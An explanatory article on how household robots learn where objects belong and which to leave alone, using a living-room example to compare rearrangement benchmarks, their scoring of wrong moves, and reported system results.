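# How robots learn to tidy: where objects belong and what to leave alone

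## The two judgements in tidying a room

A household tidying robot has to find the things that are out of place in a room where people live and put them where they belong. This problem is part of embodied AI, the study of AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. Researchers in the field usually treat tidying as a case of rearrangement, which *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defines as bringing a physical environment into a specified goal state.

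Much of the difficulty in tidying a room is mechanical, because the robot has to see a mug, reach it and lift it without dropping it. But the robot also has to judge where each object belongs and whether to move it at all, and better hands don't help with either judgement. Research on tidying has mostly addressed where objects belong. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, point out that earlier systems for learning a person's preferences generally predict a destination for each object without deciding whether to move it.

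### One living room, eight objects

The running example is a living room whose owner lives alone. On a Saturday afternoon, the room holds eight loose objects, four of them out of place and four where she wants them.

| Object | Where it is | Where the owner wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Used mug | Floor, beside the sofa | Kitchen counter |
| Jumper | Floor, on the rug | Bedroom drawer |
| Remote control | Windowsill | Television stand |
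| Paperback | Top of the radiator | Bookshelf |
| Cushion | Sofa | Sofa |
| Teapot | Bookshelf | Bookshelf, because she likes to look at it |
| Friend's scarf, folded | Side table | Side table, until the friend collects it |
| Half-finished jigsaw | Floor, by the window | Floor, until she finishes it |

The shelf, the stand, the drawer and the counter are receptacles, the field's word for any surface or container that can hold an object.

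An unfinished jigsaw can look like a mess to a robot. Its camera shows a few hundred bits of cardboard on the floor, some joined and most not, next to an open box, but the owner has spent a week on it. The jigsaw counts as one object because the pieces only matter together. *MessyNav* (Llontop, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a system for a robot that clears obstacles out of its own path, similarly treats a set of china cups on a table as one fragile unit.

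### A better place is not yet a reason to move

A robot could try to work out whether to move an object from where the object belongs. It would use a placement standard, meaning a learned rule or score for which receptacles are right for an object, and move the object whenever another available place scored higher than its current one. This works for the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback, but it also sends the jigsaw to the cupboard. The owner would agree that jigsaws belong in their box in the cupboard, but she doesn't want this one there today.

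Making the robot more cautious does not fix this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard scores the remote control 0.9 on the television stand and 0.4 on the windowsill, and a jigsaw 0.9 in the cupboard and 0.1 on the floor. Moving the remote control to the stand gains 0.5, and moving the jigsaw to the cupboard gains 0.8. Any threshold low enough to let the robot move the remote control also lets it clear away the jigsaw. The scores are reasonable for jigsaws in general, since hardly anyone stores them on the floor, but they don't take into account that this one is half done.

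The teapot, by contrast, stays because its owner has it out on display. A standard built from common habits would send it to the kitchen, where most people keep teapots. Collin and Ayub describe people who organise by attachment, keeping the things they love in view and hiding the rest, and people who keep things in sight because they forget whatever they cannot see.

With the scarf, the issue is who owns it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, because the phone might belong to someone. Even putting the scarf aside would be a mistake, since the friend expects to find it on the side table.

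A robot can often see signs that an object is in use if it checks for them. Llontop and colleagues give the example of an extension cord, which a robot may move if it is still in its packaging but should avoid if someone has plugged it into a socket. Similarly, the robot may move loose toy blocks, but not blocks that a child has built into something. Their system first checks whether the robot can physically move an object, and then whether it should, given the object's fragility, its value and whether the arrangement looks intentional. Their robot is trying to cross a room, not tidy it, but the judgement is much the same. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a desk-clearing robot that bins an empty juice bottle but leaves in place a laptop that is connected to a power bank.

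A placement standard often takes in little more than the names of an object and a receptacle, perhaps with the room. A robot using it can know where jigsaws go without knowing that the owner plans to finish this one tonight. In principle, one judgement could cover both where an object belongs and whether to leave it alone, if the object were described fully enough. Given "a jigsaw the owner is halfway through", a good standard would return "the floor, by the window".

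The mistakes also differ in severity. If the robot overlooks the mug, the owner carries it to the kitchen herself. If the robot scoops up the jigsaw, she loses a week's work. Moving an object that should have stayed put is a wrong move. A robot could avoid every wrong move by standing still, but then it would tidy nothing. The owner needs the robot to abstain, which means detecting the jigsaw and deciding to leave it alone. A robot that drives past because its camera missed the pieces also leaves the jigsaw intact, but only by luck.

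Wrong moves are closely related to side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require and nobody asked for. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its way, because the reward depends only on the box. The designers could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room is full of such things, so Amodei and colleagues also discuss penalties for changing the environment in general. The jigsaw case is different because the placement standard does cover jigsaws but gives the wrong answer for this one.

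### The state a room should return to

A restoration norm is the owner's standard for the state the whole room should return to, including which objects should stay where they are.

A placement standard consists of rules about kinds of object, such as "jigsaws go in the cupboard", that aren't tied to a particular time. A restoration norm covers one room at one time. This Saturday, the norm for the example room includes a jigsaw on the floor and a scarf on the side table. Once the owner has finished the jigsaw and the friend has come by for the scarf, the norm will include neither, even though the owner's placement standard will be the same.

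The norm can differ from both the room's current state and its state at an earlier moment. The mug is on the floor now, but the norm has it in the kitchen. The norm also includes the jigsaw, which would not appear in a photograph taken two weeks ago.

Whether an object is misplaced depends on the standard used to judge it. The teapot is misplaced by most people's habits but well placed by its owner's. The jigsaw violates the owner's own placement standard but is fine where it is under her restoration norm. When a system reports a misplaced object, it is therefore useful to know which standard it applied.

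### What a robot can learn from

Robots have learned these standards from three sources: a memory of the room as it was, the habits of many people, and examples from one person.

The most direct way for a robot to judge where objects belong is to remember where they were. In *Visual Room Rearrangement*, Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021) let an agent (the program that controls the robot's body) explore a room. They then remove the agent, move some objects or change how far a door or drawer stands open, and bring the agent back to restore what it saw. An episode is one run, from a set starting state until the agent stops or runs out of steps.

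Remembering the room helps the robot make both judgements, because the memory includes the things that were already right. In the task Weihs and colleagues set, they make all the changes at random, so the robot should undo every difference from the remembered room. In a real home, the owner makes some of the changes. If the robot last saw the living room before the jigsaw came out, it can't tell from memory alone that it should move the mug but leave the jigsaw.

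All of this takes place in a simulator, a program that models a physical space and what happens when a robot acts in it. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting there, which is that researchers can train and test a robot's behaviour without the cost and risk of real-world trials. Weihs and colleagues use AI2-THOR, which has 120 virtual rooms, 30 each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

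Some simplifications in simulators matter for the jigsaw. One is the list of receptacles, which varies between simulators. AI2-THOR counts sofas, beds, cups and bowls as well as table tops, while *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tidying simulated houses, counts only flat horizontal surfaces on furniture and appliances. If a list leaves out the floor, a method that chooses from the list can never choose it. Another simplification is the grasp. In *Housekeep*, the simulated robot picks up an object by pointing at it from up to 1.5 metres away, and the object is then in its possession. A jigsaw moved this way would reach the cupboard in one piece, so the simulation would miss the worst effect of moving a real one, which is that it breaks apart.

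Housekeep also illustrates learning from the habits of many people. Kant and colleagues asked people to sort the receptacles in a room by whether a given object sits there after tidying, sits there before tidying, or is unlikely to be there at all. Their episodes look much like the example room, with seven to ten objects, of which three to five are misplaced. A robot can use common habits in a house it has never seen. The majority and the owner will probably agree about the mug and the jumper but disagree about the teapot, and averaging over more people only strengthens the majority's answer, "kitchen".

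The robot can learn what this particular owner wants by asking her for examples. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), the user supplies a few placements as text, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model then condenses them into a rule, in this case that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "she put the dirty mug in the", a good model assigns a high probability to "sink" and a low one to "wardrobe". A model trained to do this on an enormous quantity of text learns a lot about the world, including where people tend to keep things.

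A few examples would be enough to teach the robot where the teapot goes, if the owner included it. Getting the robot to leave the jigsaw alone is harder, because each example only pairs an object with the receptacle it goes in. Wu and colleagues set their robot the task of putting away every object on the floor, so it will pick up the jigsaw whatever the rules contain.

### Matching words to what the camera sees

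To apply a rule about light-coloured clothes, the robot must first recognise that an object is a light-coloured piece of clothing. Many systems do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word, a sentence or an image. Similar meanings get similar lists, which can be pictured as nearby points in space. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "sweet" lies closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup".

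In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. One part of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another part does the same for text. They trained both parts together on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. At each step, the model receives N images and their N texts, which form N² possible pairs, only N of them real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. With three images and three captions, for example, there are three real pairs and six false ones. Cosine similarity is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

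Unlike older image classifiers, which choose among categories set before training, CLIP can use labels that someone types at the time of use, such as "mug", "clothing", "book" and "toy". The model computes an embedding for each label and one for the photograph, then picks the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

Wu and colleagues' robot uses CLIP to classify objects, with labels taken from the nouns in the user's rules, so the user doesn't have to list everything in the house. A designer could add "half-finished jigsaw" to the labels, but without that label, this kind of classifier picks the closest one it has, even if none fits well. If the rules cover only mugs, clothing, books and toys, the robot will most likely classify the jigsaw as a toy and put it where the toys go.

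## How benchmarks define the task and score a wrong move

Researchers compare tidying robots on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The scoring determines how many points a robot loses for a wrong move. If it loses none for clearing away an unfinished jigsaw, a team that wants a high score has little reason to teach it to leave the jigsaw alone.

### Start states and goal states

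Batra and colleagues describe a room by the position and orientation of every rigid part in it. The start state, s₀, is the room as the robot finds it. The task designer chooses a set of acceptable goal states, S*, and the robot succeeds if it turns s₀ into any of them. The robot normally has no access to S*. It has to work from its own sensors and a goal specification, g, which describes the goal in some form. The designer uses S* to score the result.

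S* is a set because more than one arrangement is usually acceptable. The owner of the example room wants the paperback on the bookshelf but doesn't care which shelf, so S* includes states with the paperback on any of its shelves, provided the rest of the room is also right. A convenient way to define S* is with a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a room, such as "the mug is on the kitchen counter". A state belongs to S* if every predicate on the list is true of it.

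In principle, this covers both where objects belong and what to leave alone. The designer can add "the jigsaw is on the floor by the window" to the list, and then no state with the jigsaw in the cupboard is acceptable. But if the designer lists only the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback, the robot is free to move anything else, so S* includes states where the jigsaw is in the cupboard or in the bin.

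The definition covers where objects end up but not what happens along the way. It also excludes anything that bends, so a benchmark that follows it strictly would have to treat the jumper and the scarf as rigid.

### Five ways to give the robot a goal

Batra and colleagues list five ways to specify a goal, which differ in how much information they give the robot about objects it should leave alone.

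| Goal | What the robot receives | What it learns about the jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Target coordinates for each object to move | The jigsaw has no target, so there is no reason to move it |
| Image | A picture of the room in its goal state | It goes on the floor, if the picture is recent and shows that corner |
| Language | A description in ordinary words | Only what the words mention |
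| Experience | Time in the room while it is in its goal state | It goes on the floor, if it was out at the time |
| Predicates | A formal list, such as on(mug, counter) | Only what the list mentions |

A geometric goal already specifies which objects to move, so the robot only has to move them. An image shows both the objects that should move and those that should stay, but it can't easily show that a jumper belongs inside a drawer. Ordinary language leaves many details unspecified. Predicates are exact, and although people don't naturally talk in them, a system can translate a spoken request into predicates.

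Later benchmarks specify goals in several of these ways. In a comparison by Kant and colleagues, Habitat 2.0 uses geometric goals, BEHAVIOR (a benchmark of household activities) uses predicates, and the room-restoring task of Weihs and colleagues lets the agent experience the room in its goal state. Housekeep specifies no goal, so the agent has to infer one from common habits.

The experience goal is in effect the instruction "make it like it was before". In Batra and colleagues' example, a home robot has seen the kitchen clean and has to restore it after a messy session. The designer gives the robot a set amount of time in the clean kitchen, and the robot can keep any kind of record. This record includes objects nobody thought to mention, such as the teapot on the bookshelf.

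However, the visit also records details such as the cushion's exact position and how far the curtains were drawn, and a single visit doesn't reveal which of these the owner cares about. Batra and colleagues suggest that designers could also place the robot in "non-goal" rooms, so that it can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. They don't develop the idea, but the owner could, for example, show the robot her living room with the jigsaw boxed up and everything else unchanged, and mark that room as wrong. The robot would learn that the jigsaw's position matters. If the cushion had also been moved to the armchair, the robot couldn't tell which change made the room wrong. To learn that the cushion's position doesn't matter, it would need another acceptable room with the cushion somewhere else.

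Without such examples, the robot can only treat every difference as a mistake. This happens in Weihs and colleagues' task, where each object has one correct pose, within a tolerance.

### Completion and the do-no-harm test

Batra and colleagues score an episode by the fraction of objects of interest that end up where they should, which they call completion. Each object passes or fails by its own tolerance, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. They prefer this to averaging the distances between objects and their targets, because one or two objects far from their targets could ruin the average.

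Completion on its own ignores the rest of the room. A robot could put away the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback, sweep everything else onto the floor, and still score 100%. Batra and colleagues argue that nobody should call this a success, since a useful robot has to understand which things it ought to touch. They therefore add a "do no harm" test, which the robot either passes or fails:

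score = H × (objects of interest that pass) / (all objects of interest)

Here H is 1 if the robot passes the do-no-harm test and 0 if it fails, so a single failure means the robot gets no credit for the episode.

The simplest version of the test compares each non-task object's starting and final poses, and fails the robot if any object has moved too far. One way to measure this is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the object's old and new positions share, divided by the total volume they cover together. An object that hasn't moved has an IoU of 1. A box that slides along by a third of its length has an IoU of 0.5, because the two positions share two-thirds of the box's volume and together cover four-thirds of it.

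Batra and colleagues add that designers could tune the test for each object, "since it may not matter if some non-task objects are moved". This matters in a living room, where a robot can move a cushion but not a jigsaw. They also suggest that designers needn't publish every threshold, because working out how exact a placement has to be could be part of the robot's task. A do-no-harm test can also limit the force or acceleration on an object, which would catch a robot that dropped a teapot and then put it back on its shelf.

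The do-no-harm test still depends on someone deciding beforehand that the jigsaw is a non-task object, which the robot should leave alone. A designer working from a placement standard might instead make it a task object with the cupboard as its target, and the robot would then lose marks for not moving it.

Batra and colleagues released five testbeds with their proposal, but they state a rule against disturbing other objects for only one, a room-rearrangement task in AI2-THOR. An episode of that task fails if the agent changes an object that was the same in the start and goal states. Their house-cleanup task, in the Habitat simulator, scores the share of goal objects that end within a metre of their targets, with no stated rule about anything else. The harder levels of a table-organising contest include extra objects that aren't scored, so shoving them aside doesn't lower the score under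 the stated scoring.

### How RoomR scores a restored room

Weihs and colleagues created a dataset for their task called RoomR, with 6,000 shuffled arrangements of AI2-THOR's rooms. An object that the agent can pick up counts as back in place if the IoU between its bounding box and the goal box is at least 0.5. A door or drawer counts if its openness is within 0.2 of the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A broken object always fails, but an object facing the wrong way can pass, so a jigsaw lying face down in the right spot would count as restored.

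The harshest of their four scores is Success, which is 1 if every object in the room matches the goal and 0 otherwise. %FixedStrict gives partial credit. Let M_start be the set of objects out of place when the agent begins, and M_end the set out of place when it stops. If M_end contains any object that was not in M_start, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

1 − |M_end| / |M_start|

which is the share of the misplaced objects that the agent put right. This works much like the do-no-harm test, since one newly misplaced object cancels everything else.

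The formula depends only on where objects end up. An agent that lifts the teapot to make room for the paperback and then puts it back loses nothing. Weihs and colleagues blur this when they describe the zero as a penalty for having moved an object that should have stayed put. *SplatR* (P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024), which presents a system that compares the shuffled room with a 3D model of the original, likewise describes the score as zero if the agent moved any object that was already in its goal state. *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tidying system also tested on RoomR, keeps to the formula and applies the zero when an object moves *out of place*. The difference would matter in a home, where tidying often means lifting one thing to get at another.

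Energy remaining measures how far the room still is from its goal. A pickupable object has an energy of 0 if it is in place and less than 0.25 if its box overlaps the goal box but not enough to count as in place. If the boxes don't overlap, the energy starts at 0.5 and rises with the gap between them, reaching 1 at two metres. A broken object also has an energy of 1. The score is the total energy at the end divided by the total at the start, so an agent that does nothing scores 1, and lower is better. Physical energy is a separate measure, which Batra and colleagues recommend as a sign of efficiency.

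"Number changed" is a count of the objects whose pose the agent altered. Weihs and colleagues use it to describe behaviour and don't treat a higher or lower count as better.

P S and colleagues report two further scores. %Misplaced is the number of misplaced objects at the end divided by the number at the start, and it can exceed 1. %Fixed is the share of shuffled objects the agent put right, without the rule that sets the score to zero. The gap between %Fixed and %FixedStrict is the credit an agent loses through wrong moves. For SplatR the gap was small, about 39% against 36%, although they tested it on only 26 episodes.

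### Scores for tidying without a remembered room

RoomR can have one correct pose per object because the agent has seen the room beforehand. In the Tidy Task, which Sarch and colleagues introduced with TIDEE, the agent enters a room it has never seen. The researchers have thrown or dropped some objects away from their usual spots. An object may have several sensible places, so its distance from the original spot is a poor measure of success. Sarch and colleagues instead showed people two placements of the same object, one by TIDEE and one by a rival method, and asked which was more plausible. These votes measure how well the robot places objects that need moving, but not whether it leaves the rest of the room alone.

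*HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same task, fills that gap. It presents a household agent that plans with a language model, and reports the average number of objects "correctly moved" and "incorrectly moved". The second count covers objects the agent moved even though they were not out of place, which makes it the most direct measure of wrong moves in any of these benchmarks.

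The "correctly moved" count apparently credits the agent for picking the right object, wherever the object lands. A baseline that put out-of-place objects on random receptacles averaged 2.0 correct moves, against 2.1 or 2.2 for the systems that used a language model to decide where things go. A separate score covers the placements themselves. It is also called energy, but here it is lower when objects sit on the receptacles where AI2-THOR's tidy rooms usually have them. All the systems in this comparison used TIDEE's detector to find out-of-place objects, so their similar counts of incorrect moves, 0.2 or 0.3 per room, probably reflect the detector more than the planning.

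Housekeep judges a placement by vote. An object is correctly placed if more than half of the annotators chose that receptacle as a correct one for it. Kant and colleagues then compute:

- Episode success, which is 1 if every object in the episode is correctly placed at the end, including those that were right at the start, and 0 otherwise.
- Object success, the fraction of objects correctly placed at the end, counting only objects that were initially misplaced or that the agent picked up at some point.
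- Pick-and-place efficiency, the smallest number of picks and places that would solve the episode, divided by the number the agent made.

Object success is pass or fail, but two other scores grade the same objects by degree. One uses the share of annotators who agree with the placement, and the other uses how highly annotators ranked the receptacle.

Object success doesn't count an object that started in the right place and was never touched. If the agent picks it up, it counts as one object among several, so leaving it in the wrong place lowers the score only a little.

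### Four robots in the same living room

The example room shows how far these scores disagree. Four robots tidy it:

- The idle robot does nothing.
- The cautious robot puts away the mug, the jumper and the remote control. It leaves the paperback on the radiator and touches nothing else.
- The careless robot puts away all four misplaced objects and also clears the jigsaw into the cupboard.
- The restless robot puts away all four and also moves the cushion from the sofa to an armchair a metre away, where the owner is just as happy to have it.

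The numbers below apply if each benchmark treats the owner's wishes as the correct answers and supports every object and receptacle involved, including the floor. In RoomR's single goal state, the cushion is on the sofa. Each misplaced object starts at least two metres from its goal, and the cupboard is at least two metres from the window.

| Score | Idle | Cautious | Careless | Restless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
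| Completion, if no other object may move | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Completion, if the cushion may move | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Completion in Habitat house cleanup | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| RoomR: Success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoomR: %FixedStrict | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| RoomR: %Fixed | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| RoomR: %Misplaced (lower is better) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RoomR: energy remaining (lower is better) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
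| RoomR: number changed | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tidy Task: correctly / incorrectly moved | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Housekeep: episode success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Housekeep: object success | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Housekeep: pick-and-place efficiency | undefined | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The owner would much rather have the cautious robot than the careless one, because a paperback left on the radiator matters far less to her than losing a week's work on the jigsaw. The cautious robot also scores higher on %FixedStrict, 0.75 to 0. But the careless robot scores higher on object success, with four out of five objects correct compared with three out of four, and it gets full marks on the Habitat score.

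The object success result holds for other numbers too. Suppose a room has m misplaced objects and the robot has fixed f of them, for a score of f/m. If it fixes one more and spoils one that was fine, its score becomes (f + 1)/(m + 1), which is higher as long as there was anything left to fix (f < m). Early in an episode, the robot can spoil several objects while fixing one and still gain. A robot that put away the mug and then displaced the cushion, the teapot, the scarf and the jigsaw would score 1/8, which is higher than the idle robot's 0.

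%FixedStrict has the opposite problem. It can't go below zero, so the careless robot gets the same score as the idle one, and would even if it ruined the whole room. The score also becomes harder to earn as the number of in-place objects grows. Suppose a robot correctly leaves each in-place object alone 95% of the time, independently of the others. With the four in-place objects of the example room, it avoids any wrong move in 81% of episodes. RoomR's rooms have nearly 16 pickupable objects on average, and each episode changes at most five, so ten or more typically have to stay put. With ten, the robot avoids any wrong move in only 60% of episodes.

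Averaging %FixedStrict over episodes can hide how often a robot disturbs things it should leave alone. A robot that always fixes three-quarters of the misplaced objects and never disturbs anything else averages 0.75, but so does one that tidies perfectly in three episodes and scores zero in a fourth because it wrecks the jigsaw.

Energy remaining and %Misplaced can both rise above 1, so they can rank a destructive robot below an idle one. The robot that puts away only the mug and displaces all four in-place objects would increase the number of misplaced objects from four to seven, for a %Misplaced of 1.75. But neither score separates the cautious robot from the careless one, because one spoiled object cancels one repaired object. Energy also weighs a displaced object by distance, while the owner would weigh it by what she loses. A cushion two metres from its spot adds the full 1, but a jigsaw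 that shifts a few centimetres and comes apart could add nothing unless the simulator treats jigsaws as breakable.

The owner doesn't mind anything the restless robot did, but RoomR still fails the robot because it allows only one correct position for the cushion. The Tidy Task counts the cushion the same way as the careless robot's jigsaw. Housekeep accepts any receptacle that most annotators call correct, so the restless robot has full success and loses only efficiency, because it makes ten picks and places where eight would do. The careless robot has the same efficiency. The do-no-harm test distinguishes these two robots once the designer has tuned it to let the cushion move, and it also ranks the cautious robot above the careless one. It is the only score in the table that puts the last three robots in the order the owner would choose, though it still can't place the careless robot below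 the idle one.

Efficiency has its own oddity. The cautious robot scores 1.33 because it made six picks and places in an episode that needs eight, so it earns a bonus for leaving a job undone. In their appendix, Kant and colleagues define the score differently, as an average over the objects that the robot handled, with zero for any object that ends in the wrong place. By that definition the cautious robot scores 1, and the careless and restless robots still score 0.8. (The printed formula has its fraction upside down, but the wording is clear.)

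All of this assumes that the benchmark uses the owner's answers. Housekeep uses the majority's, and most people would probably put a jigsaw in the cupboard. Suppose the annotators agreed with the owner about the other seven objects but counted the jigsaw on the floor as misplaced. A robot that put away the other four misplaced objects and left the jigsaw alone would then have an object success of 4/5, or 0.8. The careless robot would score 1 because it also put away the jigsaw, even though the owner wanted it left alone.

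The scores in the table also don't show why a robot left an object where it was. Housekeep has a separate exploration score, the fraction of misplaced objects the robot discovered, which could show whether the cautious robot ever had the paperback in view. But an object counts as discovered once it enters the camera's field of view, even if the robot doesn't recognise it, and the score leaves out objects that were in place from the start. A robot that detects the jigsaw and decides to leave it alone therefore gets the same marks as one whose camera never pointed at the window.

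## Finding what is out of place by memory or by appearance

To leave the jigsaw alone on purpose, a robot must be able to tell which objects are out of place. It can compare the room with a memory of how the room was, or with a learned model of what tidy rooms look like. Either comparison gives it a reason to leave some objects where they are, but the two methods lead to mistakes on different objects.

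### Restoring a shuffled room

The RoomR dataset from Weihs and colleagues tests memory. It contains 120 rooms, with 50 rearrangements of each. Agents train in 80 rooms. The researchers use another 20 to choose between versions of an agent and the last 20 for the final test, so each agent is scored in rooms where it has not trained.

In the walkthrough stage of an episode, the agent has up to 250 actions to look around the room in its goal state. In the unshuffle stage, it has to undo one to five changes to the room. At most one change is to something that opens, such as a fridge or a drawer. The others are to objects the agent can pick up, none of which ends up hidden inside a cupboard.

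In the two-phase version of the task, the agent finishes the walkthrough before it starts to unshuffle, so it has to remember the whole room. The one-phase version runs both stages at once. At every step, the agent receives two images from the same viewpoint, one of the room as it should be and one of the room as it is. It needs little memory because it can compare the two images.

The goal rooms are not tidy. To create the goal arrangement for each episode, Weihs and colleagues shuffle the movable objects, then put the ones picked for that episode in arbitrary places. If the agent saw a mug on the bed during the walkthrough, it has to put the mug back on the bed, so knowing where people keep mugs doesn't help.

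The simulator doesn't require the agent to place objects precisely. If the agent puts an object down when the object's goal position is in view and within 1.5 metres, the simulator puts the object exactly in that position. An agent that picks up a correctly placed mug and puts it straight back down therefore usually leaves it in the right place. The command for opening things works only on a door or drawer that is open by the wrong amount, and it sets the right amount automatically, so the agent can't move a door or drawer wrongly.

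### The first agents often made rooms worse

Weihs and colleagues trained neural networks for about 75 million steps each. Some learned from rewards. Others learned by imitation, copying a scripted expert that had full access to the simulator's record of where everything was. The two-phase agents learned the walkthrough from rewards and the unshuffling by imitation. These are the 2021 results in the test rooms for the main agents:

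| Agent | Success | %FixedStrict | Energy remaining | Objects changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-phase, rewards | 1.1% | 5.3% | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| One-phase, imitation | 2.8% | 6.3% | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| One-phase, imitation, with a map | 3.2% | 8.9% | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Two-phase, with a map | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| Scripted expert | 83.4% | 91.2% | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The success rates are very low. Every agent that learned to unshuffle by imitation also scored above 1 in the energy column in the test rooms, which means that on average these agents left the room further from its goal than they found it. By this measure, even the most successful agent of 2021 did slightly worse than doing nothing.

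The plain imitation agent had trouble partly because it was working in unfamiliar rooms. It lowered the energy to 0.93 in the rooms where it had trained, but raised it to 1.11 in new rooms, while moving somewhat fewer objects. It had learned to pick things up by copying an expert, but hadn't learned to tell which ones to pick up in a new room.

The reward-trained agents did less harm because they did less overall, changing only 0.3 or 0.4 objects per episode. Weihs and colleagues note that when the agents did move something, they generally put it in the right place. Their inactivity was probably a failure to learn rather than restraint. The training curves flattened early, which the researchers read as a sign that the agents had got stuck in a poor strategy.

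### Better memories

Later systems mostly build an explicit record of the room before the shuffle and another after it, then compare the two, instead of using one network that learns the whole task.

*Continuous Scene Representations for Embodied AI* (Gadre, Ehsani and colleagues, 2022) stores a room as a graph. Each object is a node, each relation between two objects is an edge, and both are represented as embeddings. An embedding can capture where on the stove a kettle is, which a label such as "the stove supports the kettle" leaves out. Training makes the embeddings of the same pair of objects similar when seen from two viewpoints, and makes the embeddings of different pairs less similar. To find what moved, the system first matches objects between two visits to the room, using a separate embedding trained to ignore the surroundings. It then compares each matched object's place in the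 two graphs, and low similarity suggests the object has moved.

*A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2022) uses two 3D maps instead. The system makes one during the walkthrough and the other after the shuffle. Each map divides the room into small cubes and records what kind of object fills each one. The system then matches objects of the same kind between the maps by average colour. If an object's two positions are more than five centimetres apart, the system adds it to the list of things to move.

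That threshold suits a simulator, where objects move only when the researchers move them. In the example living room, though, the cushion moves five centimetres every time someone sits down.

For their RoomR entry, Sarch and colleagues reduced TIDEE to a memory of objects and their neighbours. The system lists each object's relations before and after, such as "bowl next to sink" and "bowl supported by countertop". It treats the object as displaced if the ratio of unchanged relations to changed ones falls below 0.35. This test is less sensitive to small shifts, since a cushion nudged along the sofa is still on the sofa and next to most of the same things.

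SplatR, from P S and colleagues, spends 20 to 30 minutes after the walkthrough building a 3D model that can render the original room from any position. As the agent moves through the shuffled room, it compares its camera view with the rendered one, patch by patch, and groups the patches that differ into objects. Plain walls and mirrors cause false alarms because the model renders them badly. The system filters these out by using CLIP to check whether a differing region looks more like a wall or a mirror than like any object on its list.

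The table below gives two-phase results for these systems, with the 2021 agent as a baseline on the same challenge. CAVR, another system in P S and colleagues' comparison, compares 3D point clouds without needing to know what kind of object each one shows.

| Method | %FixedStrict | Success | %Misplaced | Energy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 agent with a map | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
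| Graph of embeddings | 1.9% | 0.4% | not given | not given |
| TIDEE, cut down | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Two 3D maps | 16.6% | 4.7% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| CAVR | 24.3% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TIDEE + open-everything | 28.9% | 11.7% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SplatR (26 episodes) | 36.4% | 3.9% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The best success rate here is 11.7%, for a later version of TIDEE that P S and colleagues list as "TIDEE + open-everything". SplatR has the best figure in every other column, but it succeeded in only one of 26 episodes (3.9%). It never opens or closes anything, so it fails any episode that includes a door or a drawer.

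The row for the two 3D maps shows that a good score can hide wrong moves. The method restored far more objects than the 2021 agent, and more than the cut-down TIDEE by the strict measure. Yet its %Misplaced is 1.02, which means that, on average, the room had slightly more objects out of place at the end than at the start. In some episodes it restored the room well, and in others it moved enough objects out of place to cancel the gain.

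Most of that damage seems to come from poor recognition. When Trabucco and colleagues gave their system perfect labels for every object in view, its success rate rose from 4.7% to 37.6%. Telling it where to search for the displaced objects instead raised the rate only to 6.1%, and doing both raised it to 38.3%. Their system also moved fewer objects out of place when it ignored low-confidence detections. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a book on only one visit, the two maps differ and the robot tries to fix a problem that isn't there. The systems in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and better vision models should remove many such errors.

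The system also displaced fewer objects when Trabucco and colleagues gave it less time to explore, because it saw fewer objects and its maps had fewer chances to differ. Like the robot that leaves the jigsaw alone because its camera never pointed at the window, it looks better on a count of wrong moves only because it saw less.

Inaccurate sensing has a similar effect on TIDEE. The cut-down version reduced the number of misplaced objects by 6% when it had exact information about its own movements, but increased it by 1% with errors modelled on those of a real wheeled robot.

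Some recent work on rearrangement has other kinds of goal. In *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent fetches whatever a speaker asks for and uses sound to locate the speaker.

### Learning what tidy rooms look like

The full version of TIDEE is for rooms the robot has never been in and so can't remember. It learns from other rooms what a tidy room looks like, then looks for objects that don't fit.

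For training, Sarch and colleagues needed rooms where they knew which objects were out of place. They started with AI2-THOR's rooms as the designers had furnished them and counted every object as in place. They then picked five objects per room, moved each to a random spot, and either dropped it or threw it with a fixed force, with an even chance of each. The simulator computed where each object landed, with breakage switched off. This produced 8,000 messy rooms for training, 200 for validation and 100 for testing.

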